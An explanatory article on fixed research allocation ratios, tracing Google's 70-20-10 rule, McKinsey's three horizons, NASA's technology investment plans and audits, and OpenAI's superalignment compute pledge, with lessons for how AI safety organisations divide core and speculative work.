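# Fixed allocation ratios for core and speculative research: 70-20-10, the three horizons and AI safety organisations

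## What are 70-20-10 and the three horizons, and where did they come from?

An allocation ratio is a rule that divides an organisation's effort among classes of work in fixed shares, before anyone chooses individual projects. The best-known example is 70-20-10, which Google announced in 2005. It assigns 70 percent of effort to the core business, 20 percent to related areas, and 10 percent to anything else. A related scheme, the three horizons, came from the consulting firm McKinsey in the 1990s. It sorts a company's activities into businesses that earn money today, emerging businesses, and options for the distant future. The percentages come from Google's scheme, which has a separate origin from McKinsey's, though managers and business writers often treat the two schemes as a single idea.

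Both schemes come from companies, which measure success by profit. But anyone who runs a research organisation, including one that works on AI safety, must decide how much of its work should be dependable and how much should be a long shot. A safety organisation is a team, company, institute or charity whose research aims to make advanced AI systems safe. It usually pursues several research agendas, each with its own problem, methods and account of how success would help. One agenda might be to test new models for dangerous abilities before their release, which gives usable results within weeks. Another might be to find a mathematical proof that a certain kind of system will never deceive its operators. That search could fail after ten years, and in the third year it might be impossible to tell whether it was going well. Such an agenda is speculative, meaning that its chance of success is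 low or very uncertain and it offers no early test of progress.

### What the shares measure

In a research group of 100 people that adopts 70-20-10, seventy improve the methods the group already uses, twenty apply those methods to neighbouring problems, and ten try something with no track record. This split matches the ratio exactly if the director measures it by headcount.

The speculative share depends on what is counted. If the ten explorers each spend one day a week helping the core team with its deadlines, speculative work gets 8 percent of the hours. Suppose also that each person costs $200,000 a year, for a payroll of $20 million, and that the group spends another $20 million on computing. The core team runs the big experiments and uses 90 percent of the computing, while the explorers use 2 percent. If salaries are charged to the team each person belongs to, the explorers account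 for $2.4 million of the $40 million total, or 6 percent.

| What the director counts | Core | Adjacent | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Hours worked | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Money, salaries and computing together | 80% | 14% | 6% |
| Computing power | 90% | 8% | 2% |

All four rows describe the same group in the same year, so the director can truthfully report 10 percent and a critic 2 percent. Which figure is more informative depends on what the speculative work needs. A mathematician working at a whiteboard doesn't need the computing, so 2 percent may be ample. For an agenda that needs to train its own models, 2 percent could amount to closing it down without saying so.

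A group can also reach 10 percent of hours without assigning anyone to long shots full-time, by letting all 100 people spend half a day a week on them. The total equals ten full-time explorers. This arrangement may work well for problems that need many people to try many small things, but it gives no one the months of unbroken concentration that other problems require. A ratio without a unit therefore leaves out most of what a reader would want to know, and Google described its unit differently nearly every time.

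### The three horizons

The three horizons are older than 70-20-10. In *The Alchemy of Growth* (2000 paperback; first published in 1999), the McKinsey consultants Baghai, Coley and White advised companies to manage their business opportunities across three time horizons at once. Baghai later dated the first published versions of the idea to between 1995 and 1997, in a comment beneath Blank's *The Fatal Flaw of the Three Horizons Model* (2019).

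The three horizons framework is meant to help companies keep growing. Companies tend to grow more slowly as they age, and McKinsey Quarterly's *Enduring Ideas*, the firm's own short summary, attributes this to inertia replacing innovation. The framework's remedy is to manage three kinds of business at the same time.

Horizon 1 holds the core businesses, which people associate with the company's name and which bring in most of its profit and cash. The task is to extend and defend them by improving performance and getting out the remaining value. Horizon 2 holds emerging businesses, which are already growing and likely to earn substantial profits later, though they may need considerable investment first. The task is to build them. Horizon 3 holds ideas for growth further off, in which the company takes small stakes, such as a research project, a pilot programme or a minority share in someone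 else's new firm. Baghai and his colleagues describe this as seeding options. An option here is a cheap right to go further later, and the company loses little if it lets the right lapse.

The time axis in McKinsey's diagram shows how long a business takes to move from horizon 3 to horizon 2 and then to horizon 1. It is easy to misread as a schedule for when managers should turn to each horizon, but McKinsey Quarterly says they must attend to all three now. If a pilot programme needs ten years to become a main business, a company that starts pilots only after its main business fails will wait ten years for a replacement. McKinsey also gives a psychological reason. Trouble in a core business is more urgent than trouble in a research project, so without a deliberate scheme it absorbs everybody's attention.

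*The Alchemy of Growth* attaches a condition that popular summaries tend to drop. Its chapter on earning the right to grow argues that some companies should not be thinking about growth yet. The core business must first be sound and generate enough cash to fund new ventures. Otherwise the company will cut those ventures in the next downturn, and few things demoralise people more. The book's example is Warnaco, an American clothing company worth $600 million in 1986. Its sales were growing by 5 percent a year, but its profits had barely changed since 1978 and it did not earn its cost of capital. After a buyout in 1986, the new chief executive, Linda Wachner, replaced most of the top managers, merged divisions, dropped slow-selling lines and closed 15 stores. Profits rose by 250 percent in 1987. According to the book, Warnaco could consider investing in growth only after this turnaround. Wachner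 kept selling businesses until, by 1992, only underwear and menswear were left.

The reason given for preparing for growth by selling businesses that still make a profit is that managers have limited attention, and a mediocre business uses up as much of it as a promising one. The split between core and speculative work can therefore also be measured in managers' attention, though no accounting system records it.

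A reviewer of *The Alchemy of Growth* reported that the book came from a two-and-a-half-year McKinsey study with full-time teams in Sydney, Chicago and Toronto. The teams looked at 39 businesses, of which 30 had kept growing and 9 were older ones that had restarted their growth. Most of the company histories begin in the 1980s, and all end in 1996. Because every company in the sample had succeeded in some way, the study can show how growing companies arranged their affairs but not that the arrangement made them grow. Companies that also managed three horizons and then stagnated would not have been included.

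There is no sign that the book recommended a particular split. Neither McKinsey Quarterly's summary nor the publisher's description contains percentages. When Baghai corrected Blank's account of the framework in 2019, he discussed timing at length but did not mention shares. Blank had written only that McKinsey wanted companies to spread their research money over all three horizons. The numbers appear in later writing. Rework's *Three Horizons of Growth*, a guide on a software vendor's site, matches 70, 20 and 10 to horizons 1, 2 and 3, but credits the figures to Google and a 2012 *Harvard Business Review* article. References to "the 70-20-10 of the three horizons" therefore most likely combine Google's numbers with McKinsey's labels.

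### Google's rule

Google described its 70-20-10 formula to financial analysts at a meeting in Mountain View, California, on 9 February 2005. The company had expanded from web search into email, photographs and maps, and analysts wanted to know how it decided where to put its resources. *Google Reveals Its Product Formula* (Hicks, 2005) reported the explanation given by Eric Schmidt, then chief executive. Seventy percent of product investment was to go to search and advertising, 20 percent to adjacent products such as desktop search and product search, and 10 percent to the most experimental products, which Google did not know if people would use or if they would ever make money. Schmidt said the formula came from mathematical calculations by Sergey Brin, one of Google's two founders.

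Brin gave his own explanation a few weeks or months later, in Google's *2004 Founders' Letter* to shareholders. Some observers feared that side products would distract Google from search, as they had distracted earlier search companies, while others thought Google depended too much on search and ought to diversify. Brin replied that search and advertising still contributed most to the company's finances and so deserved most of the effort, but that extra resources bring diminishing returns in almost any undertaking. Google therefore set aside 20 percent for adjacent areas and the last 10 percent for anything else, which gave it "the freedom to innovate".

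Diminishing returns are a good reason to give the core less than 100 percent of the effort, but they don't explain why it should get 70 percent rather than 55 or 85. The thousandth engineer on web search adds less than the tenth did. Once the marginal return on search, the extra result from one more unit of effort, falls below that of something else, such as email, effort should move there. Setting the exact share would require knowing how quickly returns fall in each class, and neither Brin's letter nor the press reports of the analysts' meeting contain those figures or the calculations that Schmidt mentioned.

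Schmidt's own reason was that companies that forget to innovate lose when the technology next changes. This also supports some experimental share, but any share from 5 to 30 percent would fit it equally well. Hicks reports that when Google compared the formula with its existing practice, it found that it was already close to following it. Schmidt told the analysts that 70-20-10 "turns out to be roughly the right answer for us". The numbers may therefore partly describe the Google of early 2005, which had one hugely profitable product and many young ones, and Brin's mathematics may have formalised a split that had arisen without planning.

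A rival but weaker account suggests that the split was customary in Silicon Valley before it became Google's formula. According to PIworld, a trade publication for printers, Rex Briggs and Greg Stuart took the "70/20/10 Solution" in their book from a talk by Schmidt, in which he described the classic Silicon Valley mix of existing products, extensions and wild ideas. But the account is second-hand, and "classic" may be the reporter's word rather than Schmidt's.

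Google kept repeating the rule for years with the same three numbers, applying them sometimes to resources and sometimes to time. Internet News' *Google's Recipe for Profit* (2005), a second report of the analysts' meeting, describes a rule for allocating resources. Pritchard's *70-20-10*, an interview for the British newspaper *The Independent*, quotes Schmidt on shares of time. In November 2005, Schmidt told Battelle (2005), who interviewed him for the magazine *Business 2.0*, how the rule divided managers' time: 70 percent on search and ads, 20 percent on related businesses such as Google News, Google Earth and Google Local, and 10 percent on truly new things, such as a Wi-Fi project. Co-founder Larry Page wrote in Google's *2005 Founders' Letter* that the company still aimed 70 percent of its resources at search and advertising. In McKinsey Global Institute's *Eric Schmidt on business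 culture, technology, and social issues* (2011), Schmidt, by then executive chairman, spoke of an "allocation principle" and of constantly moving people around to reach the percentages.

| Who, and where | What the shares divide | Examples in the 20 percent | Examples in the 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt, February 2005, in Hicks | product investments | desktop search, product search, News | none named |
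| Schmidt at the same meeting, in Internet News | resources | News, product search, Gmail | Orkut, Keyhole |
| Brin, 2005, writing for Google | effort | Gmail, desktop search | "anything else" |
| Schmidt, 2005, in Pritchard | time | News | areas not yet known |
| Schmidt, November 2005, in Battelle | managers' time | News, Earth, Local | Wi-Fi |
| Page, a year after Brin, writing for Google | resources | none named | none named |
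| Schmidt, 2011, at McKinsey Global Institute | people | none named | none named |

A company that wants to copy Google's rule has to choose among at least four versions of it. The versions may differ because executives speaking on stage don't define their terms, but dividing managers' time differs greatly from dividing money, as the group of 100 shows.

Projects also moved between classes. In February 2005 Google classed Keyhole, a mapping company it had recently bought, as exploratory. It then turned Keyhole's software into Google Earth, which Schmidt was listing among the adjacent businesses by November. He had told the analysts that two adjacent products, Google News and the product search service Froogle, would probably become core. It makes sense to reclassify a successful experiment, but doing so changes the ratio. If the ten explorers in the group of 100 succeed and the director moves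 their project to the adjacent class, the split goes from 70-20-10 to 70-30-0, although everyone is still doing the same work. To restore it, the director must find ten people to start something new, and a group that keeps the ratio must do this after every such success. Google's classes resemble the three horizons in this way, since businesses there also move up from the third to the first.

Google used the ratio alongside a ranking of projects on their merits. Schmidt and Rosenberg recall in *How Google Works* that for years the company's main tool for managing resources was a spreadsheet of its top 100 projects, most of them with a priority from 1 to 5. The list also kept some room for projects in two other categories, "new / far out" and "skunkworks". Schmidt told Pritchard that Google looked at every project in terms of expected value, risk and return. He does not explain in any of these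 accounts what Google did when the ranking and the ratio conflicted, for example when the best candidate for the hundredth place was another improvement to search but the 10 percent was still short.

People often confuse 70-20-10 with 20 percent time, Google's practice of letting engineers spend effectively a day a week on projects they choose themselves. The confusion dates back to the announcement, when Internet News reported that Google encouraged its staff to spend 10 percent of their hours on personal projects, but Brin wrote in his letter that the figure was 20 percent. Under 70-20-10, managers decide how much effort goes to each class of project, while 20 percent time lets engineers work on anything, in any class. By Brin's account, 20 percent time produced Google Suggest, Google News and the social network Orkut. Google Suggest completes a search as the user types it, so it belongs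 to the core, while Schmidt counted Google News as adjacent and Orkut as exploratory.

The confusion matters when people credit the 10 percent with Google's inventions. Schmidt told Battelle that virtually everything new seemed to come from the engineers' 20 percent time. According to a 2012 article by the innovation consultants Bansi Nagji and Geoff Tuff, however, Page told *Fortune* that the 10 percent of resources had produced all of Google's truly new offerings. Both men were in a position to know, but they cannot both be right unless Google counted projects from 20 percent time as part of the 10 percent, which nobody in these interviews suggests.

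People who run staff training use "70-20-10" for a third rule, the claim that employees learn about 70 percent of what they need on the job, 20 percent from other people and 10 percent from formal courses. This theory of learning shares only its digits with Google's rule and has nothing to do with how a company divides its research.

### Core, adjacent and transformational

Google could define its classes by pointing at its own products, but other companies needed a general definition. *Managing Your Innovation Portfolio* (Nagji and Tuff, 2012) supplied one. It started from a diagram by the mathematician H. Igor Ansoff, which sorts plans for growth into four boxes according to whether the product and the market are new or existing. Ansoff argued that a company should use different tactics in each box.

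Nagji and Tuff kept the two questions but replaced the yes-or-no answers with scales, because they saw novelty as a matter of degree. One axis runs from using existing products and assets, through adding to them in small steps, to developing new ones. The other runs from serving existing customers, through entering neighbouring markets, to creating new markets. The company's current business sits in the bottom left corner, and three bands at increasing distances from that corner mark the three classes.

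Core work improves existing products for existing customers. Their examples are Nabisco's 100-calorie packets of Oreos, a herbicide that Dow AgroSciences began to sell as a liquid instead of a powder, and a switch from pallets to shrink-wrap that made shipping cheaper. Adjacent work takes something the company does well into a space that is new to it. Procter & Gamble's Swiffer kept the long handle of a mop and drew on the company's knowledge of what people want from clean floors, but used a new technology to win new customers. Transformational work creates new products, or whole businesses, for markets that have yet to form. Their examples are iTunes, the Tata Nano car and the experience of sitting in a Starbucks.

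Nagji and Tuff say explicitly that the matrix contains no ratio. They offer it as a way to list what a company is doing, see how much money goes to each band, and argue about whether that is the intended amount. Their claim that companies which split their innovation work 70-20-10 did better on the stock market comes from a separate study.

Nagji and Tuff think a project's band should determine how it is managed. A company can judge core work by forecasting its return, because customers can say whether they would buy a slightly different biscuit and for how much. Nobody can forecast the fifth-year sales of an entirely new kind of product. According to the article, a transformational project will be rejected if it has to pass the usual reviews, which tie each round of funding to projected profit. Presumably its team could pass them only by inventing the numbers. Nagji and Tuff would therefore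 judge an early project only by whether the company is likely to learn from it, and they report that Google has done this from the start. They would also fund it from the top of the company, because business units that have to give up 5 percent of their budgets come to see the innovation team as the enemy.

A safety organisation could draw the same grid with methods on one axis and problems on the other. Running an established test on the newest model would sit in the bottom left corner. Adapting that test to a danger no one has measured before would be adjacent, and work that needs both a new method and a new statement of the problem would lie far out. Distance on the grid measures novelty, which is only a rough guide to the odds of success, since some core problems are very hard and some new ideas work quickly. Companies can tolerate this mismatch because they eventually learn from the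 market which projects worked. Safety research lacks that feedback, so safety organisations have more reason to be careful about what exactly their classes sort by.

### By date or by uncertainty

The best-known attack on the three horizons concerns timing. Steve Blank, an entrepreneur who writes about start-ups, likes the model and considers it one of the quickest ways to set priorities in a big organisation. But he objects to the delivery times that organisations came to attach to each horizon, such as 3 to 12 months for horizon 1, 24 to 36 months for horizon 2, and 36 to 72 months for horizon 3. Blank argued that this made sense in the twentieth century, when disruptive ideas took years to research and engineer, but that a newcomer can now combine existing technology in a new way and deliver it as fast as an incumbent delivers a new feature. Uber combined a smartphone app with ordinary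 drivers, and machine learning took off on chips that Nvidia had designed for graphics. His examples from government include Russia's use of ordinary social media for political warfare. A company that expects disruption to take six years may therefore be unprepared when it comes much sooner. *Harvard Business Review* published the argument as *McKinsey's Three Horizons Model Defined Innovation for Years*, and the rest of the headline says that the model no longer applies.

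Blank chose his examples because novelty came quickly in each of them. He grants that some horizon 3 work still takes a long time, so his examples show that novelty can be fast but not how often it is. One reader commented under the article that Uber had written its first investor pitch in 2008 and had still never made a profit.

Baghai replied in the comments, politely objecting that he and his colleagues had designed a framework for growth, and that Blank was treating it as one for innovation. A business's horizon depends on when it brings in revenue and earnings, not on how inventive it is. A disruptive product that affects profits now belongs in horizon 1, and a modest improvement that will pay only in the distant future belongs in horizon 3. The book also set no dates for the horizons. Each company was to choose its own, and can shorten them if the world speeds up. The book's examples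 ranged from forestry firms, which put horizon 3 at 10 to 20 years away, to semiconductor firms, which put it at 18 months.

Uber disrupted the taxi trade within a few years, but it had no profits after a decade, so by Baghai's definition it had not reached horizon 1. Blank was measuring the time until a product reaches users, while Baghai was measuring the time until it makes a profit.

Blank accepted the correction to the history but still argued that in practice people do attach dates to the horizons, and that this does harm. Another reader gave a better example for his argument, from the drug industry.

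A drug company might be developing both a biosimilar, which is a near copy of an existing biological medicine, and a digital health product. Managers would file the biosimilar under horizon 1, as a continuation of the current business, and the digital product under horizon 3, as a possible disruption. Yet the biosimilar could take five to seven years to develop and the digital product two or three. Baghai answered that the horizons were never meant to separate breakthroughs from improvements. The reader replied that nearly every client he had seen used them that way, and Baghai conceded the point.

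Sorting projects by uncertainty avoids this difficulty, and the idea predates the dispute. McGrath, a management scholar, wrote that her first book, *The Entrepreneurial Mindset*, had advised companies to divide their time among projects at different levels of uncertainty, and she saw the same technique in the rule Schmidt described to *Business 2.0*. She was at least partly right, because Schmidt had described the last 10 percent to the analysts as the products whose users and income were in doubt. Google's adjacent class, however, depends on closeness to search.

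For the group of 100, whether it sorts projects by date or by uncertainty determines which ones get the reserved 10 percent. Suppose one team plans to spend four years extending a reliable test to every major AI model, while another wants three weeks to try an idea that will probably fail. The 10 percent goes to the four-year project if the group sorts by date, and to the three-week project if it sorts by uncertainty.

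Uncertainty is harder to audit than a date because it is a matter of opinion, and a team that wants reserved money has a reason to describe low-risk work as speculative. But an outsider can check part of the definition of a speculative agenda by asking the team what result, within a year, would show that the work was failing. A team with a good answer has an early test of progress and can compete for money in the ordinary way.

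## Do organisations that adopt a ratio keep to it?

Few organisations that announce a ratio also publish figures on where their effort went, so the evidence comes from a small number of cases. Google's executives described how they kept to their rule but released no figures. NASA published both a rule and some measurements. OpenAI made a pledge about computing power, and outsiders know whether it kept the pledge mainly through former staff and journalists.

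### Google's rooms and 20 percent time

Schmidt told Battelle that Google for a while enforced 70-20-10 by putting its projects in different rooms. Executives who had been in one room too long knew they were not spending their time correctly. He called this "sort of a stupid device" but said it had worked quite well. By late 2005, Google had people who managed how he divided his time, and he said he did spend it 70/20/10.

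The rooms gave a rough record of how managers spent their time, which may be all that a handful of executives need. They did not show what thousands of engineers were working on or where the money had gone. The only account of the result is Schmidt's, and it describes how he spent his own time.

Schmidt also defined the core broadly. He said that Page and Brin were following the ratio too, and that their 70 percent included Brin's work on new mathematics for search quality and Page's push for some very new advertising models. Either could have failed. Google sorted work by its closeness to search and advertising, so risky ideas in those areas counted towards the 70 percent and not the 10 percent.

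Schmidt said that 20 percent time, a separate practice, applied only to technical staff. The best-known evidence for it comes from *License to Pursue Dreams* (Mayer, 2006), a talk at Stanford University by Marissa Mayer, then Google's vice-president for search products. Mayer addressed the worry that Google was giving away a fifth of its engineers' productivity. She had sorted everything Google launched in the second half of 2005, along with its planned launches, by origin, and found that half had come from 20 percent time. She concluded that engineers produced two and a half times as much in that time as their hours would suggest.

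That multiple holds only if engineers spent a fifth of their hours on side projects, and Mayer counted launches but not hours. In the same talk she said that hardly anyone took every Friday off for a project. People more often worked on their main job for a few months and then spent a few weeks on their own idea, or fitted it into evenings and weekends. She also gave every launch the same weight, although much of the work on a mature product, such as keeping search fast, may never result in a launch. Her count is decent evidence that side projects supplied many of Google's new products in those six months, but weak evidence of how productive each hour spent on them was.

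Mayer thought the exact percentage mattered less than the permission, because she believed engineers' creativity came from seeing that the company trusted them. If she was right, a looser rule could have worked as well at Google, and a company that copied the 20 percent but made engineers apply for it might see no benefit.

Google seems to have moved away from its 20 percent time. In August 2013 the business news site Quartz reported that the practice was as good as dead. According to former employees, engineers now needed a manager's approval, and managers had reason to refuse because Google judged them on their teams' output. Google engineers then told Quartz that the practice survived as "120 percent time", done on top of a full job. An engineer who adds eight hours to a 40-hour week spends a sixth of the longer week on a side project, but those hours come from the engineer's own time,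 and the company has allocated no resources to exploration.

Alphabet, the holding company that Google created in 2015, does not report a 70-20-10 split. The closest equivalent in its accounts is Other Bets, a segment that holds ventures outside Google, such as the self-driving car company Waymo. In 2024 Other Bets earned about $1.6 billion and lost about $4.4 billion, so it cost roughly $6 billion to run. Alphabet as a whole spent about $49 billion on research and development that year. The loss was 9 percent of that spending and the full cost was 12 percent, which looks consistent with the 10 percent that the 2005 rule set for speculative work.

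The resemblance is probably a coincidence, because the two figures measure different things. The cost of Other Bets includes running Waymo's taxi service as well as research. Waymo has carried paying passengers for years, and under Google's old practice of promoting successful experiments it might no longer count as exploratory. Some of Alphabet's most speculative work, such as quantum computing, sits inside Google and is not shown separately in the segment figures. Alphabet's accounts group ventures by corporate structure, so they cannot be used to tell whether a tenth of its effort goes to speculative work.

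### NASA's published ratio

In its *Strategic Space Technology Investment Plan*, dated December 2012 and released in February 2013, NASA committed to spending about 70 percent of its space technology funds over four years on core technologies, 20 percent on adjacent ones and 10 percent on those it called complementary.

The classes drew on a review by the National Research Council, an advisory body, which picked out 83 high-priority technologies from NASA's long-term plans. The core class covered technologies for particular missions and eight broad areas that NASA considered indispensable, such as propulsion and radiation protection. The adjacent class covered other high priorities, such as power generation. The complementary class included the rest, which had little immediate relevance but might matter within twenty years.

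NASA also required at least 10 percent of all technology spending to go to the least mature work, whichever class it fell in. The agency grades technologies on nine readiness levels, from basic principles at level 1 to equipment proven in operation at level 9, and the rule covered levels 1 and 2. NASA therefore considered how soon it would need a technology separately from how mature the technology was, while most companies treat these as one question. A new idea for a heat shield could be both core and immature, while a complementary technology could already work in the laboratory but lack a mission that needed it.

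The agency's own staff also collected data on 1,237 projects active in fiscal year 2012, worth nearly $1 billion, and found that 71 percent of the money went to core technologies, 20 percent to adjacent ones and 9 percent to complementary ones. Work at readiness levels 1 and 2 received 18 percent, almost twice the minimum.

These figures describe spending before the plan took effect. NASA's senior leaders settled on 70-20-10 after staff had gathered the data on current projects, so the agency had to change almost nothing to meet the ratio, much like Google in 2005. A match in the first year therefore can't show that the ratio affects spending, though it may be a sensible description of a balanced organisation.

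| Who gave the figure | What it covers | Core | Adjacent | Complementary | Least mature work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's target, 2012 | all space technology, including work for particular missions | 70% | 20% | 10% | at least 10%, levels 1–2 |
| NASA, fiscal year 2012 | projects useful to many missions | 71% | 20% | 9% | 18%, levels 1–2 |
| Reuther, July 2013 | one directorate | about 72% | no figure | no figure | about 10%, levels 1–3 |

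NASA also counted technologies for particular missions as core when it set the target, but left them out of the 2012 measurement. If, for example, they had cost another $500 million that year, core work would have received 81 percent of the total, adjacent work 13 percent and complementary work 6 percent. The actual cost varied from year to year with the missions, and the plan gives no figure for it, so it is unclear how far NASA was from its target ratio.

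The third row comes from a briefing by a senior official in NASA's Space Technology Mission Directorate, which NASA had created that year. Reuther (2013), in *Space Technology Mission Directorate Overview*, reported that about 72 percent of the directorate's investments were in core areas and about 10 percent were in work of low maturity, which he called consistent with the National Research Council's advice. But he counted levels 1 to 3 as low maturity, while the council and the plan had counted only levels 1 and 2. Any level 3 project in his total would bring the share on the original definition below the required 10 percent.

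### What the auditors found inside the classes

NASA's Office of Inspector General examined the system two years later in *NASA's Efforts to Manage Its Space Technology Portfolio* (2015). By then the agency had about 1,400 technology projects. The auditors reported no measured split between the three classes, but they looked at what NASA had put into them.

The auditors traced 222 of the plan's core and adjacent technologies to NASA's long-term plans and found that 139 were not high priorities. The core included 34 of the 37 technologies in robotics and autonomous systems, although the National Research Council had ranked only 8 of them as high priorities. It also included both solar electric propulsion, one of the most urgent needs for a journey to Mars, and solar sails, which the council had ranked low. A manager could have spent the whole 70 percent on low-ranked core technologies and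 still complied with the ratio. The auditors accepted that NASA needed a broad portfolio and had to weigh other agencies' priorities, but warned that such broad classes could dilute funding for the most important technologies.

The spending figures gave some support to that worry. In fiscal year 2014 NASA spent nearly three times as much on scientific instruments and sensors as on the areas the council had called urgent for sending people into deep space, such as life support. Between 2012 and 2014, the shares of spending on human health and on the systems astronauts would use at their destination fell slightly. In 2013 NASA's Office of the Chief Technologist had complained that the agency was underfunding radiation protection while it paid for work on 3D printing, in which private companies were investing about $1.3 billion. Allocating 70 percent to the core did not prevent this, because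 these were choices about how to divide money within the core.

TechPort, the database NASA had built to track and manage its portfolio, would not have made the shares easy to check either. The auditors sampled 49 active projects and found no entry for 16 of them, including solar electric propulsion, on which NASA was spending $35.9 million that year. Another 9 had entries but no budget data for 2014, so about half the sample had no budget figure for that year. The auditors did not say that they had chosen the sample at random, so the proportion across all 1,400 projects could be higher or lower.

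One official told the auditors that some of the gaps were deliberate. According to the official, project managers withheld or manipulated data, including budgets and their projects' technical areas, and staff deleted as many as 35 projects after NASA opened the database to the public. This is one person's account, but a separate review in December 2014 supports part of it. In that review, staff at NASA's research centres admitted leaving out information for fear of losing work to rival centres. A project's technical area helps to determine its class, so the people who supplied the data for any measured ratio had something to gain from distorting it.

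At NASA, the Technology Executive Council was responsible for balancing the portfolio but lacked clear authority to move money. It brought together the heads of the main divisions, but it had no charter and did not appear on the agency's official chart. In March 2013 all its members signed a recommendation that the science division finish a new spacecraft generator, which promised more electricity from about a fifth of the plutonium. The science division began to cancel the project four months later and completed the cancellation in October. Its officials said the decision was theirs. The auditors did not dispute the merits of the decision but criticised the confusion over who could make it.

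NASA had already begun to repair the data by importing financial figures directly from its accounting system and locking them so that project managers could not alter them. The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at NASA* (2026) praised the way TechPort links contracts and grants to the missions they serve. Those links make it easier to see what a project is for, which is one of the facts needed for a count by class.

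### From fixed shares to ranked gaps

After the 2015 audit, NASA (2017) kept the 70/20/10 ratio in its *Strategic Technology Investment Plan* but renamed the classes critical, enhancing and transformational. It also kept the minimum of 10 percent for readiness levels 1 and 2. The agency promised to compare its spending with the plan every year, and the council, which now had a charter, could recommend changes. An undated set of NASA slides lists an annual assessment that informs the budget process, so the checks seem to have become routine.

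NASA weakened the commitment in the same document by calling the shares "notional" and a starting point for judging balance. Managers can miss a notional share, unlike a target, without having to explain why.

The last 10 percent had been for Complementary technologies, which had little immediate relevance. It was now for Transformational technologies, which were revolutionary, high-risk and often immature but could have a very large effect. NASA was now sorting technologies by uncertainty instead of by when they would be needed, so a safe technology that no mission needed for fifteen years would have fitted the old class but not the new one. The plan also covered aeronautics for the first time. Any later figure of 10 percent would therefore describe a different kind of work and be a share of a different total, so comparing it with the 2012 figure could not show a trend.

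By then the space technology division was adopting another way to set priorities. *Strategic Framework for NASA's Space Technology Mission Directorate*, by Earle, Carrier and colleagues, describes how from October 2016 the division began to organise investment around the effects it wanted and the obstacles in the way. The NASA Office of Inspector General examined the division again in its *Review of NASA's Space Technology Mission Directorate Portfolio* (2022), and described a process in which industry and other parts of NASA identify and rank technology gaps. Two years later, the division's head was still presenting ranked shortfalls as the basis for investment (Vogel, *Tech Base Philosophy*, 2024). NASA seems to have stopped using 70/20/10 to guide this division, though it may never have formally repealed the ratio.

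The 2022 audit suggests one reason a fixed ratio would have been hard to apply. Congress directed more than 60 percent of the division's spending to particular technologies and programmes, including $227 million for refuelling satellites in orbit and $110 million for nuclear propulsion. The division's budget had grown from $575 million in 2012 to $1.1 billion, but it had about as much discretionary money as when it started. If its managers had applied 70/20/10 to the money they controlled, the 10 percent share would have been less than 4 percent of the whole budget.

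Even the share for early-stage work depends on what is counted. In fiscal year 2021 the division spent $117.5 million of its $1.1 billion on the portfolio for its earliest and riskiest ideas, just under 11 percent. The same portfolio managed a further $227 million of awards to small businesses from a separate budget. Including them raises the share to 31 percent.

NASA can't treat the ratio for its small-business money as notional, because the law requires it to spend 3.65 percent of its research budget for outside organisations on these programmes. Congress specified both the percentage and the budget it applies to. The ratio is based on the kind of recipient rather than on how uncertain the research is, so some of the money goes to fairly safe work, but it can also keep a slow project alive. An eleven-person company used a series of these awards, beginning in 1997, to develop an ultraviolet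 laser that now helps the Perseverance rover look for signs of past life on Mars. The head of the company told NASA that no venture capitalist would have waited the 17 years it took.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on superalignment, its name for the problem of keeping AI systems much smarter than people under human control. Chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike were to lead it. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort, which it hoped would solve the problem within four years. Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems.

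The words "secured to date" limit the promise to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, though many people remembered it as a fifth of all the company's computing power. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the team would be due 20, or 5 a year if the company spread them evenly over the four years. If the whole company was using 200 units a year by the fourth year, the team's 5 units would be 2.5 percent of the total, and OpenAI would still have kept its promise. The announcement also set no schedule, so the company could leave most of the 20 units until the end of the four years.

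By most accounts, OpenAI did not deliver even this. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that his group had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* reported that month, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's computing had never come close to 20 percent. These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI published no usage figures that could settle the matter. But Leike was in a position to know, and his public complaint is consistent with their account.

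In July 2024 five American senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. Sam Altman, the chief executive, replied on X at the start of August that the company was committed to allocating at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. The 20 percent was no longer limited to the computing that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but it now covered everything the company counts as safety, rather than one team working on one very hard problem. Tests of new models before release and filters that block harmful requests could both count, so OpenAI could meet the new commitment in full without giving any computing to the speculative research for which it had made the original promise.

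The same could happen without bad faith in the group of 100 described earlier. If the director promises 10 percent to "new approaches" and later reports 10 percent for "research", the group may no longer have anyone exploring new approaches, even though the percentage is unchanged. An outsider could notice this if the director had defined the category in writing when making the promise.

### Raids and drift

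A ratio usually breaks down through a series of reasonable exceptions. Suppose the group of 100 faces a deadline and the director borrows the ten explorers for three months. Speculative work then gets 7.5 percent of the year's effort, although the staff list still shows ten explorers at the end of the year. A second such loan in the same year lowers the share to 5 percent. Each loan is easy to defend because the urgent work, unlike the speculative work, has a due date and a customer. At OpenAI, the superalignment team wanted chips that the company also needed to train and run its products.

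Shortages sometimes hit mature projects before speculative ones. Over fiscal years 2011 to 2015, Congress gave NASA's space technology programme over $2 billion less than the agency had proposed in its 2011 budget request. The NASA Office of Inspector General lists delays and reductions that followed, which fell on large demonstration projects well past the stage of basic ideas. They included a two-year delay to a test flight of solar electric propulsion and a three-year delay to a system for laser communication from deep space. Cutting one of these expensive projects saved more than closing dozens of small studies. About 90 percent of the projects NASA counted in 2012 cost less than $500,000 each. Cheap speculative work may be safer in a budget crisis than in a staffing crisis, when managers want people rather than money.

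Companies can also lose their riskier work gradually, without a crisis. The best-known figures come from *Is It Real?*, a Harvard Business Review article by George Day, a marketing professor at the Wharton School. Major innovations fell from 20.4 percent of companies' development portfolios in 1990 to 11.5 percent in 2004, while the number of growth projects rose. Minor innovations made up 85 to 90 percent of the average portfolio. Day did not select companies that had adopted a ratio, so his figures can't show that ratios fail. They suggest what happens when companies approve projects one at a time without setting an overall balance.

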